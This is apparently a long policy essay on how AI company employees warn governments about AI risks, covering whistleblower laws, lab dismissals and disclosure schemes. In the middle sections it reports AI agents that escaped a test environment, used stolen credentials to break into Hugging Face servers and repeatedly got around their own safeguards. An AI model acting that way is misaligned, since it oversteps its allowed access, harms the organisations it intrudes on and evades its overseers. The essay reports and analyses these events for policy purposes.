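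Two other details in the New Yorker's account support the official's interpretation. Altman reportedly stressed national competition to officials, but careful, internationally coordinated development to people worried about safety. And in 2017 OpenAI's second-in-command, Greg Brockman, reportedly suggested playing world powers against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which refusing to fund OpenAI would become "kind of dangerous" for any country. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. The company calls this description "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, but former employees stand by it. Even if the former employees are right, the plan was Brockman's and does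 not show what Altman believed about China.

Altman responded to the article in a blog post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He called the article "incendiary", said he was not proud of being conflict-averse, and admitted to many mistakes. The quoted passages don't mention the meetings about China, so the public account depends on officials' recollections of private conversations that began nine years before the article appeared.

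### What laboratory staff told Gladstone

Employees of AI companies also passed their worries to the government through Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. Two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, started giving briefings in 2021. They told TIME (*U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*) that many officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them.

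Late that year the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022, after briefings by Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, the bureau invited bids for a report it could use to decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract to advise the government on a question it had encouraged the government to ask.

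Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned in *Defense in Depth* that people might use advanced AI as a weapon or to make one, and that developers might lose control of their own systems. Over thirteen months, they had consulted more than two hundred people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, and employees of cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI laboratories. The report describes its sources in the laboratories as "formal and informal contacts".

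According to TIME, some of Gladstone's conversations suggested that many safety workers worried about perverse incentives driving their executives' decisions. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes "significant concerns" among workers at some of the leading companies. Safety staff were well placed to notice if a company had cut a test short to meet a launch date. They also risked their jobs by telling an outsider, so Gladstone had good reason not to name them.

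Because the sources were anonymous, readers could not judge how much the conversations proved. The figure of two hundred covers everyone Gladstone spoke to, and Gladstone did not say in the executive summary how many of them worked at the laboratories or how it found them. If it started with people it knew and asked them for introductions, it would have heard mainly from people with similar views. If three engineers described the same abandoned safety test, they might all have seen it, or two might have heard about it from the third. Gladstone could have asked them, but readers could not. The summary also cites an unnamed safety researcher who thought the technology's risks would be greatest just as it seemed about to deliver its greatest benefits. Gladstone paraphrased this remark, so readers do not have the researcher's exact words.

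Readers could check other parts of the report more easily. Harris and colleagues cited published statements by Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic to show that company leaders took the dangers seriously. TIME reports that Harris and colleagues were also influenced by how cheaply users could remove a model's safety guardrails if they had its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Published research had demonstrated this removal. But the summary cites an earlier survey by the same three authors for the claim that poor security could let an adversary steal American AI systems and use them against the United States.

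Gladstone's requests were ambitious. It wanted officials to begin with interim safeguards and export controls, because it thought AI was moving too fast for ordinary policymaking. Congress would then create an agency to license advanced AI, and governments would later set up an international one. Gladstone proposed making it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, perhaps just above what developers had used for the best models of the time.

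Harris and colleagues proposed deciding how strict the rules should be by using the "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch to match the best in existence. Their example was a set of rules under which training an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would take 18 months even on worst-case assumptions. An employee's account of pressure at work might show that a company neglects safety, but it is little help in deciding whether the right figure is 18 months or six, or whether a ban would push the work abroad. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that specialists should vet them.

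The authors also had their own interests. Gladstone sold briefings, and the report urged the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI. Beall had left the company to start a political action committee, which launched the day the report came out and aimed to raise millions of dollars to promote AI safety in the 2024 elections. The Harris brothers could reply that they came from the technology industry and were recommending rules that much of it would hate.

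Gladstone delivered the 247-page report in February 2024 and published it in March. The first page states that its views are not those of the US government. TIME asked the State Department about the report and about whether it had added AI to its list of risks, but received no answer. Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at a Washington research institute, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs unless an outside shock changed its approach. As he predicted, the government did not adopt the ban, and developers have since trained many more powerful models.

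The warning about loss of control looks stronger than it did in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. This confirms that a developer can temporarily lose control of its agents. Gladstone had warned more broadly that advanced systems built with current techniques might be uncontrollable and might turn against people by default. The attack is only limited evidence for that, because the agents carried it out to complete an assigned task.

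### Companies brief officials about their own models

By 2026 company leaders could raise their concerns directly with members of the cabinet. Before the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Altman spent weeks in talks with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI had made "many changes" during them, according to Fortune (2026).

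Altman did not say what the changes were. They could have been stronger protections against hacking, a slower release, or improvements OpenAI had already planned. The order of events is consistent with officials having made the models safer, but Altman's account does not establish that they did. Finding out would require knowing which changes the officials had asked for and what OpenAI had intended to do before the talks.

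Later that month Altman was due to brief the White House on OpenAI's most powerful model, according to *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), which relies on a report by Axios. President Trump was preparing a voluntary process for approving the most advanced models before their public release, and Altman wanted speedy approval. The process had grown out of Trump's June executive order, which focused on cybersecurity and national security.

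Altman's briefing concerned an OpenAI model that had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The model had also broken into another company's systems without being told to and had repeatedly got around its own safeguards. The break-in was already public, so the briefing could not have been the first warning of it. At most, Altman could add details that OpenAI had not published.

The officials could be much more confident about the mathematics than about the safeguards. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof, and anyone with enough training could do the same. Investigators needed OpenAI's internal records to check an account of the break-in. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own servers but not what the agents had done inside OpenAI. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident, but METR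 did not publish its report until late August.

Like Edward Teller in the 1980s, Altman was describing his own side's technology to officials who could not easily test it. Teller wanted support for a laser weapon that did not work yet, so he had a reason to exaggerate what it could do. Altman wanted permission to release a model that worked well enough to be dangerous, which gave him a reason both to exaggerate its abilities and to play down the trouble it might cause.

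OpenAI also had to tell organisations about harm that its agents had already done. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company spent the following months reviewing the agents' activities and notifying organisations whose systems they had affected. An organisation can act on such a notice at once by changing its passwords and searching its records for signs of intruders. Delay also does more harm than it did before the war, when a government that heard about uranium a month late lost a month of research. An intruder with a stolen password may be in the organisation's network until the notice arrives.

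### OpenAI dismisses two researchers in 2024

Some employees who discussed AI's dangers with people outside their companies lost their jobs. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company accused the two men of leaking information. Their report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation, and it was unclear what the men had allegedly leaked.

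In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document on safety and security with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. He had also sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies, and he said the company told him this memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

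Managers may have had another motive, because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn. That might have made them less forgiving, but it does not show that the alleged leak was an excuse.

### OpenAI dismisses three more in 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's board members and safety committees, urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

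Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and people or other programs can read this text for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Developers would lose this check if a model's reasoning became unreadable or stopped reflecting what it did. Korbak wrote that he had been raising this problem for months and believed OpenAI had dismissed him for it.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

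Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable and had removed sensitive details from his materials before sharing them. Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances, and that employees who worked closely with outside groups might be next.

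OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives their statement in full. They wrote that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

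These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have told METR something he was not authorised to share even if talking to METR was his job. Balesni may have removed everything he considered sensitive but left in something the company's policy covered. OpenAI could be right about what the researchers did even if, as they say, it never told them what that was. They may also have broken a rule that many colleagues break, and OpenAI may have enforced it only against people it wanted to remove.

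OpenAI did not publish the information that would help to decide between these explanations. It did not say which policies the researchers had broken, what information was involved, who received it or whether anyone was harmed. It also did not say whether the three had done the same thing or how it had treated similar cases. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private. This is a reasonable default, because an employee may not want an employer to publish accusations, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold the details from the employees themselves. Balesni had invited OpenAI to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns.

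None of the published accounts involves a warning to a government. Korbak named METR, an outside organisation that OpenAI had brought in. The researchers addressed their letter to people inside the company before they posted it publicly. If Korbak had reported the same worries to a regulator, a whistleblower law might have protected him, depending on its terms. The case still matters to officials who need an independent check on a developer's briefing, because they may depend on groups like METR, and METR depends on employees who feel free to answer its questions.

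The dismissals could discourage those employees whichever account is true. OpenAI did not explain which disclosure was forbidden, so other researchers don't know what to avoid when they talk to METR, and a cautious employee might tell it as little as possible.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In September Altman had promised to give outside evaluators more access, after Anthropic made a similar commitment. In its reply to the letter, OpenAI repeated the promise and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, but did not name them. Korbak's fear will be easier to judge once it is clear whether METR has one of these contracts and how much the assessors are allowed to see.

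Employees can also attract officials' attention by speaking publicly. After the Hugging Face attack, a researcher at Anthropic resigned and gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. KJZZ reported that the resignation caught lawmakers' attention. The OpenAI researchers' letter was more restrained, and OpenAI said it agreed that companies should keep their models monitorable. A lawmaker reading that exchange would learn that both sides consider monitoring important, but would still have to ask OpenAI or its assessors whether the company is losing the ability to monitor its models.

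## Formal reporting channels for AI developers' staff

Several laws now give AI researchers a formal channel for warning a government, so they no longer have to find a friend of the president, as Szilard did. However, most of these laws still protect only people who report a breach of law.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, known as Right to Warn, on 4 June 2024. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their own systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments. Many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated", and confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

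They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism that reveals no trade secrets, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. In return, they accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists.

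### Who and what California protects

California legislators tried to close part of the gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that the governor signed in September 2025. Its whistleblower provisions, in effect since 1 January 2026, apply to frontier developers, which the law defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. More companies have probably qualified since.

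SB 53 gives its new protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss of property, and loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. An engineer in the sales department who sees an alarming test result is probably not covered. Contractors are not covered, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

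A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The definition, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

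- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, and that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however much damage it does. Employees may also find it hard to estimate the damage in advance. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of conduct this part of the law covers, because it was a cyberattack without human oversight. But if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack and expected it to cost $200 million and injure nobody, this part of the law would not have protected his warning.

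The statute's text on FindLaw lists the permitted recipients: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could not have relied on this provision for what they told METR. It might protect warnings they gave their managers.

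The employee is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals the danger. California's older, general whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a breach of law to a government agency, including employees SB 53 does not cover. SB 53 gave developers new legal duties, so employees can now report more kinds of misconduct under the older law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. If a large developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, and an employee has test results showing that it can, she may be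 able to report the false statement without estimating how many people might die.

### Inside the company and in court

Large developers must also provide an internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

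An employee needs only good faith to use this process, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI notes that someone who makes an honest report on weak evidence has therefore used the channel properly, but may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her. The company could often identify her, because few people may have seen a particular test, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying. SB 53 requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't specify who should run it. If the company's lawyers run it, employees may hesitate to report, because the lawyers' duty is to the company.

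An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in how she was treated. The developer must then prove, by the more demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This shift in the burden of proof matters because an employer can usually offer another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denied the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and under an ordinary burden of proof the employee loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

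A judge can also order a temporary remedy, such as reinstating the employee, before the case is over. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider how the retaliation might discourage her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes, so the prospect of damages is a much stronger deterrent.

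California can protect employees who report a danger, but its protections do not oblige anyone to deal with that danger. LawAI writes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

### Would a telephone call count?

SB 53 doesn't require external reports to be in writing. A covered employee who phones a federal agency and describes a catastrophic danger has a good case that she made a protected disclosure. It is less clear whether the law would protect her if she called someone she knows.

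The statute doesn't define "federal authority". LawAI considers the term broad but warns that it may exclude members of Congress. An employee who warns a friend at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, can argue that she has told CAISI itself. Her argument would be weaker if the friend collected trade statistics for the same department, or if she mentioned the danger over dinner without asking him to act. Using an intermediary from outside government would be riskier still. Alexander Sachs held no government office when he took Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and someone in his position would not be on California's list.

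She would also need evidence that the law protected her. An unrecorded call leaves little proof of what she said, and her employer could describe it as a leak. Afterwards, she could send a short email to the official's work address with the date and substance of the warning. That would help her in court, but it would also create a record that might reveal her identity, and people make informal calls partly to avoid such records.

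Some AI staff may have another protection that campaigners rarely discuss. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite a federal statute on government contractors as a model for protecting more people. That statute already forbids contractors to punish employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a parallel one covers defence contracts. Employees may report to members of Congress, inspectors general and the federal employee who oversees the contract, among others. Four developers of frontier AI each won a Pentagon contract in 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million apiece, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). An employee at one of these companies could have a good claim to protection if she called the official managing her company's contract, but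 a weaker one if she called a friend in another office. It is less clear whether the danger has to be connected with the contract.

Congress may strengthen the rules for contractors. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that on 21 May the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal employees. Newsroom America (2026) reported that the bill was listed for the House floor on 30 November. Such reprisals could happen in AI, where an official who depends on a company's model may not welcome bad news about it.

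### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that a similar standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe.

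LawAI favours the bill because it would protect people who can't point to a breach of law. Gitau and colleagues also support it, but want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They may be overstating the burden, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She would have to show only that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate. Even so, when deciding whether to speak, she would have to predict how a court would judge a response she might know little about.

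Under the bill, any member of Congress could receive a report, which would settle a question that SB 53 leaves open. But among executive agencies it lists only the Attorney General, the "appropriate regulatory official" and regulatory or law-enforcement agencies. CAISI may not fit that description. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that the centre has no formal authorisation from Congress, and the guidelines it would write under that draft are voluntary. The National Security Agency does not regulate AI companies either. So the bill might not protect an employee who took her claim to the officials best able to check it, though it might protect her if she told a member of Congress with no technical staff.

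An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), a law firm article on Legal 500, describes a six-year limit for bringing a claim, but that limit applies to the court action. For the first complaint, the bill adopts the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that allows only 90 days, so an employee who relied on the six-year limit might file too late.

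An employee who won her case under the bill would get her job back, compensation and twice her lost pay. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't mention shares, which can be worth far more than a senior researcher's salary. Unlike California's law, it doesn't provide for temporary court orders, and it doesn't protect foreign employees against threats to their visas. It would also offer no reward for reporting, unlike the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

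Senator Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended coverage to contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors. In late September Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, and it was still pending on 5 November.

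The amendment's prospects depend on difficult negotiations over the defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress still had to agree on the bill and faced disputes over spending and military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the spending dispute to be resolved together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

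Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken whistleblower protection in California. Introduced in the House in July 2026, it would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If the final text replaced the whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53, employees would be worse off unless federal law protected them equally well.

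### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential online portal. According to a law firm's note published by Mondaq, she can already act under the state's data security law, federal hacking law and her general civil powers. From 1 January 2027 she will also be able to sue under the state's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. Workers who know of an unreported incident will then be able to report it to her as a breach of the law.

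Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes an early version of the act that prohibited retaliation against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Even without the RAISE Act, New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which LawAI notes can include significant harm to a single person. The law's list of public bodies includes legislatures, government agencies and their employees, so a telephone call to an official is more likely to qualify than in California. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger.

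Since August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has extended the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports.

The directive protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and also relatives who might face retaliation in their own jobs. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the sender within three months what they have done or plan to do. The directive also protects people who go public because they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, which SB 53 does not explicitly cover.

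European whistleblower protection still depends on a breach of law, but the AI Act makes a breach easier to find because it obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider that discovers a grave danger and ignores it has probably broken that rule, whereas in America the same conduct may be legal. An engineer in San Francisco can send information to the AI Office, but she would be unwise to rely on European law to protect her job.

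Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken the law. She can tell her employer or, on certain conditions, a regulator from an official list or a member of Parliament. She normally has to meet stricter conditions to be protected for telling anyone else, including a friend in a ministry.

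The same act voids an agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, therefore could not enforce a non-disparagement clause against a worker for making one. But the clause could still deter criticism that does not qualify as a protected disclosure, and a worker would have to judge whether hers qualified before she spoke.

### Agreements that keep staff quiet

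A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed Right to Warn, refused a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues write that he put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk, and that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Grassley also wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements.

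SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. The federal bill would prevent employees from signing away their rights, including by agreeing to take disputes to private arbitration. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also forbid companies from discouraging reporting, because an employee who reads in her contract that she must never discuss her work with outsiders may obey even if no court would enforce that term.

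They suggest SEC Rule 21F-17 as a model. It forbids anyone to impede a person from talking directly to SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule can apply to private companies, but it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An employee can report a possible fraud if a company tells investors that its model has passed every safety test when it has not. But if the company tells investors the truth about a dangerous model, the SEC may have nothing to investigate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar limit. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it may protect staff of listed companies who report fraud or breaches of SEC rules.

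The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure can be direct or indirect, which might help someone who used an intermediary, but it must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an employee who gives an official her company's secret test results because the model is dangerous, if she does not suspect a violation. It also does not provide a general defence against dismissal.

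Company policies can fill some of these gaps because companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and offers an anonymous reporting line. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, which set rules for managing dangerous models, provided for anonymous reports of possible breaches. Anthropic also promised that any non-disparagement clause would leave staff free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. This promise addressed one of the Right to Warn requests more directly than a hotline does. But a channel for reporting breaches of a company's rules is of limited use to someone who thinks the rules are too weak, and a company can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did when it replaced much of its own in February 2026.

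### Reports that companies make

The laws described so far rely on individuals willing to risk their careers. In July 2024 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a system called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They borrowed the idea from computer security, as Microsoft's team later did when it found the flaw in DNA-screening software.

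The proposed system has three kinds of participant. Finders, who may be developers, outside evaluators or other researchers, discover that a model can do something dangerous. They report to a coordinator, a government clearing house that collects the evidence and decides which reports matter. The coordinator passes those reports to defenders, the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. For example, if a developer found that its model could disable the controls of water-treatment plants, the coordinator might tell the agency responsible for infrastructure security, which could help the plants repair their systems before the model was released. The proposal allows for both compulsory and voluntary reports.

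Parts of this system now exist, mainly for computer security. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that he also told agencies to develop classified tests and to set up an AI cybersecurity clearing house with industry. The AI companies' private warning about encryption followed much the same path, with the companies as finders and the NSA alerting defenders.

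The federal route remains voluntary. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report the results of certain safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In California, developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of their risk assessments. Incident reports usually come after some harm has occurred, whereas the 2024 proposal was meant to give defenders time to prepare. LawAI adds that the California office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

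S. 5601, a bill two senators introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2026, would require the Pentagon's largest AI contractors to report within 72 hours any information presenting an acute national security risk. The Defense Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The bill would also provide voluntary guidance for contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It resembles the 2024 proposal in requiring notice of risks as well as incidents, but it would apply only to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI.

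In all these arrangements the company decides what to report. An employee who thinks her managers have misjudged a test, or described it too favourably, still needs her own way to report her concerns.

### An evaluator who sees a danger but no breach

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer in San Francisco tests an unreleased model. In seven of twenty sessions, the model helps a tester with no chemistry training solve a problem in making a nerve agent that he could not solve with earlier models. The company plans to release the model with a filter that blocks such questions, but the evaluator expects users to get around it within days. Her managers disagree, and the company's published safety framework allows the release. The company has made no false statement, so she sees no violation of the law.

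She is almost certainly a covered employee, because her job is to assess this kind of risk. A nerve agent released in a crowded station could kill more than 50 people in one incident, and helping to make a chemical weapon is on California's list. SB 53 also applies to a model's development, so she doesn't have to wait for its release. Her case is weakest on the quality of the model's help. The law excludes harm from information that is already public, and the tester never made anything. Before she reports, she should find out how much of the model's answer was in textbooks and whether it amounted to expert-level assistance.

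The table compares her options under California law.

| Route | Protection under SB 53 | Confidentiality | Duty to respond | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, with reasonable cause | None required | None | Only if someone writes it down |
| Anonymous internal channel | Good faith is enough to use it; a retaliation claim needs reasonable cause | Anonymous, but the company may guess who reported | Monthly updates on the investigation | Quarterly report to officers and directors |
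| State attorney general | Yes, with reasonable cause | SB 53 does not require it | Must refer hotline calls to the right authority, but has no clear duty to act on a lawful danger | Likely |
| Federal agency | Yes, if it is a "federal authority" | Depends on the agency | None under SB 53 | Likely |
| Personal contact in government | Uncertain | Depends on the contact's discretion | None | Often none |
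| Outside evaluator | No | Depends on contracts | None under SB 53 | The evaluator's own notes, if any |

The internal channel gives her the clearest right to an answer, but the company that answers her already disagrees with her. The attorney general is independent of the company but may lack the expertise to judge the test and the power to delay the release. CAISI has staff who can judge the test but no clear power to act on their judgement.

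If the model is instead good at helping people hack, SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk would not apply, whatever the likely damage, because a person would be directing the attack. The federal bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond properly. In London she would have a claim if she reasonably believed that the hacking was likely to endanger someone's health or safety, for example by disabling a hospital's equipment.

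Staff at independent evaluation organisations are in a worse position than a developer's own employees. California's new protections don't cover them, and Gitau and colleagues argue that the federal bill would not either, because they neither work for the developer nor have a contract with it. The developer may not be able to dismiss them, but it can stop giving their organisation access to its models. Gitau and colleagues want the law to cover anyone a developer has given access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. Until Congress makes that change, managers at these organisations may worry that if an employee warns the government, the developer will not let them test its next model.

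If the developer's evaluator wants a government expert to see her results before the release, she could start with a dated memo to her manager and then send the same information to both the attorney general and CAISI. She could still ask a friend at CAISI which colleague should receive it, without describing the test to him.

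## Judging private warnings: reliability, justification and accountability

The law may protect an employee who warns a government agency, but officials still have to decide whether to believe her. Earlier warnings offer some guidance. The table has separate grades for technical claims and claims about rivals, because many warners were right about one and wrong about the other.

| Warning | Technical claim | Claim about a rival | Warner's stake | Independent check | Outcome |
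|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banting, from 1937 | Right | Wrong about Germany | Wanted a weapons programme | None known | Helped start Canada's programme |
| Harteck and Groth, 1939 | Right | None | Wanted research money | The Army's own enquiries | German Army took over fission research |
| Szilard and Einstein, 1939 | Partly right: a bomb was possible, but not the kind they imagined | Partly right: Germany was interested but made little progress | Szilard wanted money for experiments | None commissioned | A committee and $6,000 |
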